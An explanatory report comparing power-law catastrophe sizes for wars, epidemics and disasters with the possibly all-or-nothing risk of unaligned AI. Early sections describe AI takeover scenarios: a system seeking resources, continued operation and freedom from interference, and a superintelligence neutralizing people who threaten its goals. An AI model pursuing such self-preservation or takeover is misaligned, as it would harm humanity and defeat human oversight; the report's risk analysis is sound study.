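# Catastrophe size: power laws for pandemics and asteroids, and all-or-nothing risks such as unaligned AI

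## The question and the terms it needs

The study of global catastrophic risk deals with events that could kill a large part of humanity or end its history. These events differ in how likely they are and in the range of sizes they can take. Epidemics, for example, vary widely in size. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least about 1,000 people. The smallest is an influenza outbreak of 1972–73, which killed about 1,000, and the largest is the Black Death of the fourteenth century, which killed 75 to 200 million. Most of the others are close to the low end.

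Unlike pandemics and asteroids, unaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject, may be an all-or-nothing risk. A system with the means and motive to kill a tenth of humanity might well be able to kill or subdue everyone else, while one without them might kill few people or none. If so, an AI catastrophe of intermediate size, comparable to the 1918 influenza pandemic, is very unlikely.

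Researchers usually describe the first pattern with a power law, a simple formula for how quickly events become rarer with size. Dangers of the second kind are all-or-nothing risks, whose outcomes are mostly either little harm or total loss.

### Severity and the power law

Severity is the size of a catastrophe, which can be measured in energy released, money lost or people killed. Deaths are the natural measure for most of the dangers in this report, either as a count or as a share of everyone alive, and the two can rank events differently. According to Cirillo and Taleb's figures, the Antonine Plague of 165–180 killed about 7.5 million people, a quarter of the toll of HIV/AIDS. But that was 3.7 percent of a world population of some 202 million, and the same share of the 2020 population would be about 283 million people.

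The exceedance probability is the chance that an event is at least as large as a given size x, written P(X ≥ x). Under a power law this chance falls as a fixed power of the size:

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^−α, for x ≥ x_min

Here x_min is the size at which the law starts to hold. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) point out in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, so a claim that something follows one is nearly always about the tail, the part of the distribution above x_min. The exponent α sets how steeply the chance falls as size increases. The formula is a straight line with slope −α on a graph where both axes are logarithmic.

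If a type of disaster follows the power law from 1,000 deaths upward, with α = 1, then one event in ten reaches 10,000 deaths and one in a hundred reaches 100,000. Each tenfold increase in size makes events ten times rarer. A lower exponent makes the largest events much less rare.

| Chance that an event with at least 1,000 deaths reaches | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 deaths | 1 in 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
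| 1 million deaths | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 million deaths | 1 in 316 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

These are chances per event. The chance per year also depends on how often events above the minimum occur, which can change while the exponent stays the same.

A distribution has a fat tail if very large values are far more likely than they would be under a bell curve. By this loose definition, every power law has a fat tail, but some other distributions do too, so it is easier to show that a danger has a fat tail than that it follows a power law. Cirillo and Taleb use "fat tail" more strictly, for distributions in which the probability of exceeding a given value eventually falls as a power law.

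Averages are misleading when a distribution has a fat tail. Clauset and colleagues contrast human height with the size of towns. An adult American man is about 180 cm tall on average, and even the most extreme exceptions are within a factor of two of that. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in the 2000 census, but this figure is of little use because much of the population lives in places hundreds of times larger. Epidemics are similar to towns in this respect. The median death toll on Cirillo and Taleb's list is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million, because a few epidemics account for nearly all the deaths. The Black Death alone, at the midpoint of its estimates, accounts for about two fifths of the total.

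Car crashes are the standard example of a thin tail. Hanson (2007) notes in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* that most crashes involve one or two vehicles and hardly any involve a hundred; if crashes followed a power law at all, it would have a high exponent. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports 39,254 deaths on American roads in 2024 and 41,025 the year before. A change of 4 percent is unsurprising when the total comes from thousands of small, separate accidents, none of which could shift it noticeably. One year's toll is therefore a decent guide to the next year's for car crashes, but a terrible one for epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb complain that commentators overlook this difference when they compare the average toll of a disease with that of car accidents or falls from ladders.

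A power law for deaths has no upper limit, so taken literally it gives some probability to an event that kills more people than exist. The world population caps the number of deaths, so the power law has to fail somewhere below that cap. Records of past disasters contain almost no events in the range where it would fail.

### Reading an exponent

The most common mistake in reading published exponents is to confuse the exponent of the probability density with that of the exceedance probability. Clauset and colleagues report the exponent of the density, which describes how likely sizes near x are. The exceedance probability adds up the density over all sizes from x upward, which lowers the exponent by one. Their typical range of 2 to 3 is therefore a range of 1 to 2 for the exceedance probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, often uses a tail parameter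 ξ instead, which is 1/α, where α is the exceedance exponent, so a larger ξ means a fatter tail.

The same result can be written with several different numbers. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) fitted a curve to epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and obtained ξ = 1.40. They also give the exponent as −0.71. In the notation used above, α is 0.71 and the density exponent would be 1.71. With α = 0.71, an epidemic ten times as intense is about 5 times rarer. Mistaking 1.71 for the exceedance exponent would make it about 51 times rarer, and the error grows by another factor of ten with each further tenfold increase in intensity. From here on, α means the exceedance exponent.

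The exponent also depends on how size is measured. For earthquakes, the published values Hanson collected are about 1 for energy released and 0.41 for both deaths and money lost. A tenfold rise in energy therefore makes an earthquake about ten times rarer, while a tenfold rise in deaths makes it only 2.6 times rarer. Across the disasters in his survey, exponents for energy tend to exceed those for money, which tend to exceed those for deaths. Large shocks seem to do harm out of proportion to their physical force. Hanson suspects that social collapse after the shock may be part of the reason, though he grants that the pattern does not prove it.

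The exponent also depends on how size is measured. The energy of an asteroid impact grows with the cube of the asteroid's diameter if density and speed stay the same, so an energy exponent of 1 corresponds to a diameter exponent of 3. Marani and colleagues' exponent of 0.71 is for epidemic intensity, which they define as the number of deaths divided by world population and by the length of the epidemic in years. The plague pandemic that began in 1855 killed some 18.5 million people by Cirillo and Taleb's estimate, but its intensity was low because it lasted about a century.

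### Extinction, existential catastrophe and takeover

"Global catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. *Extinction of the human species* records two proposals. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggest 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and the Global Challenges Foundation uses the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, now about 800 million people. The 1918 influenza meets only the first threshold. It killed 50 to 100 million people, or 3 to 5 percent of humanity, according to estimates in *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, a 2015 post by Nick Beckstead for the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Black Death, which killed 17 to 45 percent of the world's population, meets both.

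An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the simpler part of the definition, since it means that nobody is left. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys what the other part should cover, using cases in which humanity survives. In one, the survivors of a nuclear war or pandemic live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilization. In another, a totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the world. In a third, the climate is so damaged that the Earth can permanently support far fewer people.

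Whether a catastrophe counts as existential depends largely on whether the damage is permanent, which nobody can observe at the time. Greaves notes that a person living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it would last. Similarly, whether a pandemic that killed a third of humanity was an existential catastrophe would depend on what the survivors did over the following centuries. A death toll short of extinction is therefore never enough to decide the question.

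Greaves argues that human extinction need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if other beings with human-like intelligence and sentience took over from us, and some positions in population ethics cast doubt on whether early extinction would be very bad. The definition above includes every human extinction, regardless of these disputes.

Unaligned AI is only one way for AI to do great harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate it from harmful use by people, failures within organizations and reckless deployment under competition. The distinction matters because a terrorist with a capable assistant and a system acting on its own may produce quite different ranges of harm. An AI can be unaligned without being conscious or hating people. More resources, continued operation and freedom from interference can all help a system complete its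 task, whatever that is, and people may be in the way. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that whether a system seeks these things depends on how it works and on the constraints around it, so a capable AI need not seek power.

An AI takeover occurs when AI systems seize lasting control over humanity's future, whether or not anyone dies. A takeover that killed no one would have a severity of zero on a scale of deaths but could still be an existential catastrophe. A death count can therefore miss the worst outcome from AI, although it works well enough for epidemics and asteroids. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore list permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint from extinction and irreversible collapse, and add that it could happen through gradual delegation, without a decisive event.

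The extinction ratio of a danger is the chance that an event kills everyone, given that it kills at least a tenth of humanity. A risk is all-or-nothing if this ratio, or the matching ratio for permanent loss of control, is high. The ratio does not measure how likely the danger is. Someone can think an AI takeover is very unlikely and still believe that if AI ever killed a billion people of its own accord, it would probably not stop there.

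### Where the contrast comes from

The power-law half of the comparison draws heavily on a 2008 chapter by the economist Hanson. He modeled many kinds of disasters with power laws and concluded that for some, including wars and plagues, most of the expected harm comes from the very largest events. He acknowledged that the exponents hold only within the range of the data and that other researchers dispute whether a power law is the best description. He offered it as a reference case, in which a danger warrants more worry if its giant events are more frequent than the law implies, and less if they are rarer.

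The idea that AI is an all-or-nothing risk appears in a well-known statement by Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In a passage Beckstead quotes in his post, Muehlhauser wrote that AI may be the most urgent existential risk, partly because it is more likely than other dangers to be "a full-blown existential catastrophe (as opposed to a merely billions dead catastrophe)". He argued that people adapt, that some already have bunkers with food, water and medicine, and that enough of them would survive a nuclear war, a supervirus, a supervolcano or many asteroid impacts for the species to continue. Unlike those dangers, he argued, a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, could seek out the people it recognized as threats to its goals and neutralize them.

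*Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a starker version, in which AI brings wealth and power until it crosses a threshold that nobody can locate, and then kills everyone. The approach to catastrophe would therefore look like success. The supplement compares AI to an imaginary nuclear plant that grows more profitable the more its owners enrich the uranium, until at some unknown level of enrichment it ignites the atmosphere.

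Beckstead disagreed with Muehlhauser's emphasis. For nearly every danger he knew of, he thought a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions was much more likely than extinction, and he argued that both deserve attention. He named advanced AI as a possible exception but was unsure, because he thought people deliberately misusing AI was arguably more likely than a misaligned AI causing extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki raise a related doubt. They argue that because people live across the globe in very different circumstances, an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

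This disagreement raises three questions. The first is whether the two shapes are real. Records of epidemics and asteroids can be used to test this, though they include few of the largest events. There is no record of an AI takeover, so the case there has to rest on argument. The second question is which dangers have which shape, since nuclear war and engineered pandemics fit neither example neatly. The third is how the shape of a risk should affect how much to spend on extreme events rather than moderate ones, and whether to rely on preventing disasters, containing them once they begin, or learning from smaller ones that people survive.

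## Where the expected deaths lie when sizes follow a power law

Beckstead points out that a catastrophe killing hundreds of millions is much more likely than extinction. This is true of any danger that follows a power law, because larger events are always rarer. But the most likely catastrophes need not account for most of the expected deaths, which are deaths multiplied by their probability. A 1 percent chance of losing a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, and so does a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 billion.

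Most deaths in war can come from a few of the largest conflicts. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson sorted deadly conflicts between 1820 and 1945 by death toll, in powers of ten. *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (Cederman, 2001) reports that Richardson found 188 with about 1,000 deaths, 63 with about 10,000, 24 with about 100,000, 5 with about a million, and 2, the world wars, with about 10 million. The smallest class contains two thirds of the conflicts, but multiplying each count by its size gives that class less than 1 percent of the deaths and the two world wars about 70 percent.

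### Chance multiplied by size

The same multiplication works for any power law. Events that kill between 10x and 100x people kill ten times as many on average as events that kill between x and 10x, but they are 10^α times rarer. Each tenfold increase in size therefore multiplies expected deaths by 10 / 10^α, or 10^(1−α).

To get the full formula, multiply the probability density of the power law, α · x_min^α · x^(−α−1), by the size x and integrate from x to 10x:

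expected deaths between x and 10x = [α (10^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α)] · x_min^α · x^(1−α)

Only the last factor depends on x, so expected deaths scale as x^(1−α). The largest events therefore dominate if α is below 1, and the smallest dominate if it is above 1. As α approaches 1, the bracket approaches the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, and at α = 1 every factor of ten in size contributes equally. Hanson illustrates this case with the energy of earthquakes. Those that release between E/2 and E are twice as common as those that release between E and 2E, but each releases half as much, so the two groups release the same total energy.

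Suppose each disaster of a certain type kills between 100,000 and 10 billion people, a range of five factors of ten. The upper limit is slightly more than the number of people alive.

| Deaths per event | Share of events, α = 0.6 | Share of expected deaths, α = 0.6 | Share of events, α = 1.4 | Share of expected deaths, α = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 1 million | 75% | 1.5% | 96% | 61% |
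| 1 to 10 million | 19% | 4% | 3.8% | 24% |
| 10 to 100 million | 4.7% | 10% | 0.15% | 10% |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 1.2% | 24% | 0.006% | 4% |
| 1 to 10 billion | 0.3% | 61% | 0.0002% | 1.5% |

With α = 0.6, only 3 events in 1,000 kill more than a billion people, but they account for 61 percent of the expected deaths. With α = 1.4 the shares are reversed, and the smallest events account for most of the expected deaths. Most events are near the bottom of the range in both cases, so we can't tell which case we are in from the fact that moderate events are more common than extreme ones.

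Large events still matter when the exponent α is above 1. When α is 1.4, the deadliest tenth of events accounts for about half of all deaths, according to a formula in Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. As α falls to 1, the share of deaths from the deadliest tenth, or even the deadliest hundredth, approaches 100%.

### Why the average can be infinite

If size has no upper limit and α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, because each factor of ten in size contributes at least as much to it as the one before. When α is above 1, the contributions shrink fast enough that the mean is finite and equals x_min · α / (α − 1).

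World population limits the deaths from any one event, so the mean is finite, but it can still depend heavily on the limit. In the example above with α = 0.6, the mean is about 15 million deaths per event if the limit is 10 billion and about 6 million if it is 1 billion. With α = 1.4, the mean is about 350,000 under either limit. When the exponent is below 1, the mean therefore depends mostly on events of sizes that nobody has observed.

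Economists who study insurance have the same problem, since the amount of money in the world is also finite. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, defend infinite-mean models because they often fit real losses better than the alternatives. Analysts can impose a bound or substitute a thinner tail, but Chen and Wang warn that these corrections can give varying or misleading results. They also don't consider such models exotic, since dividing 1 by a random number between 0 and 1 gives a quantity with an infinite mean.

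The average size of past events is always finite, because there are finitely many of them, but Newman explains that a second record of the same process could have a very different average. The largest of n events typically grows as n^(1/α). With α = 0.6, a record ten times as long typically has a largest event about 46 times as large and an average between four and five times as high. Most short records contain none of the giant events, so their averages are usually too low.

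In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines that Americans' heights follow a power law but still average about 1.7 meters. About 180 million people would be 17 cm tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring them in random order would record long runs of tiny people, then someone tall enough to change the running average sharply.

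This also makes trends hard to detect. Clauset counts 10 large wars, with at least 26,625 battle deaths each, that began between 1914 and 1939, and only 5 that began between 1940 and 2003. When he simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, about 62 percent contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the postwar one. The postwar pattern would have to last roughly another century before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. If the underlying risk has stayed constant, he puts the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War at 43 percent per century.

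Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, tried to correct the average. They collected 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths, and found a tail so fat that the mean seemed infinite. Taken literally, this would imply that war will eventually drive humans extinct. They therefore transformed the data so that no war could kill more than the 7.2 billion people then alive, and estimated that the true mean was at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded wars. A later version in Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts it at three times or more. The multiplier doubled between versions, which suggests that the data constrain it only loosely.

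### Published exponents for disasters

So the main thing to know about a danger of this kind is whether α is above or below 1. Hanson collected published estimates of α for many such dangers.

| Disaster | Measure of size | α |
|---|---|---|
| Windstorms | Energy | 12 |
| Terrorist attacks | Deaths | 1.4 |
| Tornadoes | Deaths | 1.4 |
| Floods | Deaths | 1.35 |
| Earthquakes | Energy, or land area disrupted | 1 |
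| Asteroid impacts, Pacific hurricanes | Energy | About 1 |
| Hurricanes | Money lost | 0.98 |
| Forest fires | Area burned | 0.66 |
| Hurricanes | Deaths | 0.58 |
| Earthquakes | Deaths, or money lost | 0.41 |
| Wars | Deaths | 0.41 |
| Whooping cough and measles | Deaths | 0.26 |

He concludes that windstorms can be set aside, that floods, tornadoes and terrorist attacks deserve only some concern, and that dangers with low exponents deserve much more. He argues that if a danger's damage has an exponent below 1, a society willing to spend money on small events should be willing to spend far more on the largest, which would hurt a large fraction of the world's population. He adds that this conclusion weakens if preparing for small events has benefits of its own. Large wars and plagues also often start as small ones, so stopping the small ones may be the best protection against the large.

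The arithmetic is sound, but some of the exponents in the list are less reliable than others. The exponent of 12 for windstorms is based on energy, which is a poor guide to harm. Chen and Wang cite an exponent of around 0.7 for losses from some wind catastrophes, which would move windstorms from the bottom of Hanson's list of worries to near the top. For earthquake losses they cite a range of 0.6 to 1.5, so the exponent could be above or below 1. The figure for plagues is based on two familiar childhood diseases, which may be a poor model for a new pandemic. An earthquake strikes only one region, so the power law for earthquake deaths must fail long before the toll reaches a large share of humanity, whatever the exponent.

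### How often catastrophes have happened

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt estimated how often catastrophes of a given size occur. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and episodes of forced labor, and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity. Seventeen of these killed at least 1 percent in less than a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics.

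Eleven of the 17 events have occurred since 1500, a rate of about 2 percent a year. Among events that kill more than 1 percent of humanity, the chance of an event is roughly inversely proportional to its size. Steinhardt therefore infers a rate of 0.2 percent a year for events that kill a tenth of humanity, or about a 5 percent chance over 25 years. This rate is less secure than the 2 percent rate because it comes from the fitted pattern rather than from a count of such events.

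Steinhardt's pattern is a power law with α = 1 in the notation used here, which is the borderline case. If it held up to the largest possible events, those that kill 1 to 10 percent of humanity would cause about 3.7 million expected deaths a year at today's population, and those that kill 10 to 100 percent would cause another 3.7 million. This total combines dangers with different exponents, so we cannot tell from it which of them are dominated by their largest events.

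Steinhardt warns that the records are very likely biased. The number of recorded catastrophes seems to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s in every category, even famines, which better technology should have made rarer. Many earlier events probably went unrecorded, in which case the true rates are higher. The bias may also distort the shape of the distribution. Extending the power law down to events that kill 0.1 percent of humanity predicts one every five years, but Steinhardt finds one about every twelve. Either the lists are missing smaller events or the sizes never followed a power law.

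### Testing for a power law

For a long time researchers identified power laws by eye. They plotted the sizes on logarithmic axes and read the exponent from the slope of the best straight line through the points. Clauset and colleagues tested this method on 10,000 artificial values whose true exponent was 1.5. Fitting lines to histograms produced estimates between 0.19 and 0.5. Estimates from cumulative plots were closer, at 1.37 to 1.57, but the reported margin of error did not indicate when they were wrong.

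They recommend maximum likelihood instead, which picks the exponent that makes the observed sizes most probable. For n events above the threshold x_min, with sizes x_1 to x_n, the estimate for the exceedance exponent is

α = n / [ln(x_1/x_min) + ln(x_2/x_min) + … + ln(x_n/x_min)]

with a standard error of about α/√n. On the artificial data this gave 1.50.

The formula needs a threshold. Setting it too low includes events that do not follow the power law and biases the exponent, while setting it too high discards good data, a serious loss when there are only a hundred wars. Clauset and colleagues try each possible threshold and keep the one that gives the smallest maximum gap between the fitted curve and the data.

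A formula for estimating a power law's exponent returns a value for any data, including data that don't follow a power law, so the fit has to be tested. One test is to generate thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fit each one the same way, and count how many lie further from their own fitted curve than the real data lie from theirs. The test rejects the power law if a tenth or fewer do. Passing is weak evidence when the sample is small, because with 100 values or fewer, data from quite different distributions usually pass too.

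The last step is therefore to compare the power law directly with its rivals. The most important is the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. On logarithmic axes, it can look almost straight over a wide range before it bends downward. Of the 24 data sets that Clauset and colleagues examined, from city populations to solar flares, 17 passed the test of fit, but the power law clearly fit better than all its rivals for only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. The sizes of wars and terrorist attacks were equally consistent with a power law and a log-normal. For forest fires and the strength of Californian earthquakes, the test rejected the pure power law, and a version that drops off faster at large sizes fit much better.

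A log-normal keeps getting steeper as size increases, so even if it looks like a power law with α = 0.6 over the range of past events, it eventually becomes steeper than a power law with α = 1. Beyond that point, larger events contribute less and less to expected deaths. Whether the worst imaginable war contributes most can therefore depend on which curve we use, even if both fit past wars equally well.

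### Wars and terrorism

Estimates for war depend heavily on the method, even if we assume that a power law is correct. For each exponent, the right-hand columns below give the share of events above the threshold that are at least 1,000 times the threshold size, and the share of expected deaths that comes from the top factor of ten in size if the range covers five factors of ten.

| Estimate | Data and measure | Method | α | At least 1,000 times the threshold | Share in the top factor of ten |
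|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cederman | Interstate wars 1820–1997, battle deaths | Straight line through a cumulative plot | 0.41 | 1 in 17 | 74% |
| Clauset | Interstate wars 1823–2003, battle deaths | Maximum likelihood, 51 wars above 7,061 deaths | 0.53 ± 0.07 | 1 in 39 | 66% |
| Clauset and colleagues | Wars 1816–1980, battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring countries | Maximum likelihood, threshold of 2.1 | 0.7 ± 0.2 | 1 in 126 | 52% |
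| Newman | Same measure and period | Maximum likelihood, threshold of 3 | 0.80 ± 0.09 | 1 in 251 | 41% |

Hanson's figure for wars, which comes from the straight-line method, is the lowest of the four. Cederman and Clauset used versions of the Correlates of War database, so the increase from 0.41 to 0.53 is largely due to the method and to leaving out the smaller wars. The two lower rows use the same measure and nearly the same wars, and differ from each other mainly in the threshold.

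The jump between the upper and lower pairs has more to do with what counts as a large war. The Second World War had by far the most battle deaths, at 16.6 million. But the 1932–35 war between Paraguay and Bolivia killed the largest share of the population of the countries involved, 382 people per 10,000, compared with 106 in the Second World War. Clauset is wary of dividing by population, especially the whole world's, because that means assuming everyone contributes equally to violence wherever they live. On that assumption, doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. His objection also applies to Steinhardt's count, though a share of humanity is the natural unit for anyone worried about extinction.

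All four estimates are still below 1, by at least one standard error where one is given. As long as the power law holds, the largest wars dominate expected deaths whichever method is right, though the extent depends on the method.

The statistics cannot separate a power law from a log-normal, so it helps to know how wars become large. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tracks annual battle deaths within conflicts from 1946 to 2008. Fighting was about as likely to become 10 or even 100 times deadlier from one year to the next as to subside by the same factor. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but interstate wars showed no such tendency. A simple model based on these changes reproduces the historical spread of war sizes, and without escalation it produces too few large wars. This gives some reason to expect the tail to continue beyond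 the wars on record, at least for wars between states, although the model was also fitted to wars that stopped far short of killing most of humanity.

Terrorism has an exponent above 1. Hanson's figure of 1.4 agrees with the result that Clauset and colleagues obtained by fitting the attacks with at least 12 deaths among 9,101 attacks between 1968 and 2006. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) gives 1.91 ± 0.22 for attacks with at least 39 deaths in a second database. The chance that an attack above the threshold is at least 1,000 times deadlier than the threshold is about 1 in 16,000 under the lower exponent and 1 in 540,000 under the higher. Under both, the smaller attacks above the threshold account for most of the expected deaths. A new weapon could change that, since the exponents describe only the methods that terrorists have used so far.

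Whether most deaths come from large or small events can also depend on what counts as one event. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 for whole wars but about 1.5 for violent events within a single war. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* finds mostly 1.5 to 2.5 for events in those two wars, though with weaker statistical support than hoped. So across all wars, most deaths come from the few very large ones, but within a war, most come from the many smaller clashes and attacks.

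## Why epidemic sizes vary so widely, and whether they follow a power law

Epidemics can grow large for a simpler reason than wars can. Each infected person may infect several others, so small differences in how fast a disease spreads, or in how long it spreads before something stops it, become enormous differences in the final toll. Such growth can produce a power law in several ways, but these lead to different exponents, and it is unclear whether any of them explains the worldwide record of epidemic sizes.

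### Growth that stops at a random time

Suppose the toll of an epidemic grows exponentially at a rate g, so that after time t it is x_min · e^(gt). Suppose also that a change of season, a quarantine or luck can end this growth at any moment, and that this happens at a constant rate s. The chance that growth lasts at least time t is then e^(−st).

To reach a toll of x, growth has to last for a time ln(x/x_min)/g. Putting this into the second formula gives

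P(X ≥ x) = e^(−s · ln(x/x_min)/g) = (x/x_min)^(−s/g)

This is a power law with exponent α = s/g, the stopping rate divided by the growth rate. A disease that spreads quickly and is hard to stop has a low α.

Of the epidemics that reach any given size, a share of 2^(−α) at least double from there. That share is half if α is 1, 65 percent if α is 0.62, and 79 percent if α is 0.34. The differences compound with each doubling. Ten doublings multiply the toll by about a thousand, and the chance of getting through all ten is about 1 in 1,000 if α is 1, 1 in 74 if α is 0.62, and 1 in 11 if α is 0.34.

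The constant stopping rate is a weak assumption. Governments and citizens usually do more to stop an epidemic as deaths mount, which raises s and makes the largest epidemics rarer than the formula implies. Differences between diseases make the largest epidemics more common. If 99 percent of outbreaks come from diseases with α = 2 and 1 percent from diseases with α = 0.5, then more than 99 percent of the outbreaks that grow to a thousand times the minimum size come from the second group. The diseases with the lowest ratio of stopping to growth cause most of the very largest epidemics, even if they account for a tiny minority of all outbreaks.

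Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, point to a related model in which new outbreaks appear, grow in proportion to their current size, and die out. They consider these three features the minimum ingredients of any epidemic process. If the growth rate varies a lot, the power-law exponent is close to 1.

### Chains of infection near the threshold

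The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune. In the simplest model of contagion, the Galton–Watson branching process, each case independently infects a random number of others, averaging R0. Corral (2020) uses this model in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* to examine when the death toll would follow a power law, assuming that a fixed fraction of infected people die.

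If R0 is below 1, chains of infection die out and large tolls are exponentially rare. If R0 is above 1, a chain either dies out early by luck or grows until too few people are left to infect. With R0 = 2 and a Poisson distribution for the number of people each case infects, about 20 percent of chains that start from one person die out, and the rest infect about 80 percent of the population if nobody intervenes. Outcomes in between are very unlikely. A single disease that spreads unchecked therefore produces an all-or-nothing pattern of infections, so the wide range of epidemic sizes in the historical record needs further explanation.

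The exception is R0 = 1, where sizes follow a power law with α = 1/2. Each case then causes one more on average, so the average number of cases per generation, counting chains that have died out, stays at one. Most chains die early, but those that survive to the nth generation have roughly n cases in it, so the chance of surviving that long must be roughly 1/n. By then, a surviving chain has accumulated roughly n² cases. Reaching x cases therefore takes about √x generations, which has a probability of about 1/√x, or x^(−1/2). Roughly one chain in a hundred reaches 10,000 cases, and one in a thousand reaches a million.

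Epidemic sizes follow a power law up to large outbreaks only if R0 is very close to the threshold of 1. The power law breaks down at around 200 cases when R0 is 0.9, and at around 20,000 when R0 is 0.99. It would be a strange coincidence if diseases had values this close to 1, and most of the famous ones do not.

Corral suggests that societies push epidemics toward the threshold of one new infection per case. When many people die, the public takes measures that reduce the number of new infections per case, ideally to slightly below 1. The epidemic would then stay near the threshold for much of its course, whatever its original R0. Physicists call this self-organized criticality, and here it would give α = 1/2. Corral describes the scenario as highly idealized, because the real exponent would depend on the mix of diseases and on how people respond to them. The scenario also seems to fit the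 Black Death poorly, because people at the time had few measures that worked.

### Forest fires and superspreaders

In a forest-fire model, trees grow slowly on a grid and an occasional spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. Over time the forest becomes a patchwork of bare ground and connected stands, so fires vary widely in size. For an infectious disease, the trees are people who can catch it, the sparks are imported cases, and births replace the people who have become immune. Marani and colleagues note that researchers have used such models to explain power laws in short records of single diseases and in small populations, citing work on measles and cholera. The analogy suits diseases that return repeatedly to the same population. It fits a new pathogen less well when nobody is immune, because that corresponds to a forest with no bare ground.

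Superspreading means that a few infected people cause a large share of new cases. Wong and Collins (2020), in *Evidence that coronavirus superspreading is fat-tailed*, collected 60 events in which one person directly infected more than about six others, 45 of them from COVID-19 and 15 from SARS, a related disease. The largest was a cluster of 187 infections in a Hong Kong apartment building. Epidemiologists usually model the number of people each case infects as a negative binomial distribution, which has a thin tail, but Wong and Collins found that a power law with α between 1 and 2 fitted the events much better. The result still held when they randomly altered each count by up to half, and South Korean contact-tracing records gave a similar tail.

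This exponent describes the number of people infected by one person, not the size of an epidemic. Cirillo and Taleb mention superspreaders as a plausible contributor to the fat tail of epidemic deaths. But Corral points out that in the branching model at its threshold, extreme superspreading raises α above 1/2, which makes the tail of epidemic sizes thinner. If each case causes one new case on average and a few people infect dozens, most people must infect nobody, so most chains end almost immediately. For superspreading with an exponent γ between 1 and 2, the exponent for the size of the whole chain is 1/γ. Wong and Collins's range would therefore give α between 0.5 and 1. Several of the estimates for historical epidemics fall in that range, but it is so wide that the agreement is weak evidence.

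Superspreading can also make a disease easier to stop. Wong and Collins simulated an epidemic among 1,000 people in two networks with the same average number of contacts, and isolated everyone with more than ten contacts. In the network where the number of contacts varied widely from person to person, this isolated about a fifth of the people and brought the epidemic under control. In the more equal network, it isolated about half and did not control the epidemic.

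Superspreading by individuals is well documented, and the forest-fire analogy has some support for single diseases in small populations. There is much less evidence for a mechanism at the global scale, so the case for a power law in the world's epidemics is almost entirely statistical. Marani and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had explored whether forest-fire models could explain the pattern they found across many diseases, partly because their measure combines an epidemic's size with its duration. Cirillo and Taleb did not address the mechanism.

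### Two records of past epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb's data cover 72 epidemics over about 2,500 years. They fitted the tail to the 25 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths and estimated ξ = 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. This corresponds to an α of about 0.62 in this report's notation. A range of two standard errors around their estimate puts α between about 0.4 and 1.7, so the data suggest an exponent below 1 but don't exclude one above it. They acknowledge that more data could show the average to be finite, though they think their plots suggest it is infinite.

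They also corrected the average death toll for the limit that world population sets, as they had done for wars. The correction raised the average from 13.9 million to 20.1 million for epidemics above their threshold, and from 4.9 million to about 7 million for all epidemics on the list.

Old death tolls are often guesses, so they repeated the fit on 10,000 copies of the data in which each toll varied at random by up to 20 percent. The estimate of ξ stayed above 1 every time. Removing between one and seven epidemics at random did not change this result either. These checks show that the result does not depend on one or two entries. They do little to rule out errors that all run in the same direction, which could arise if chroniclers tended to record only the worst epidemics.

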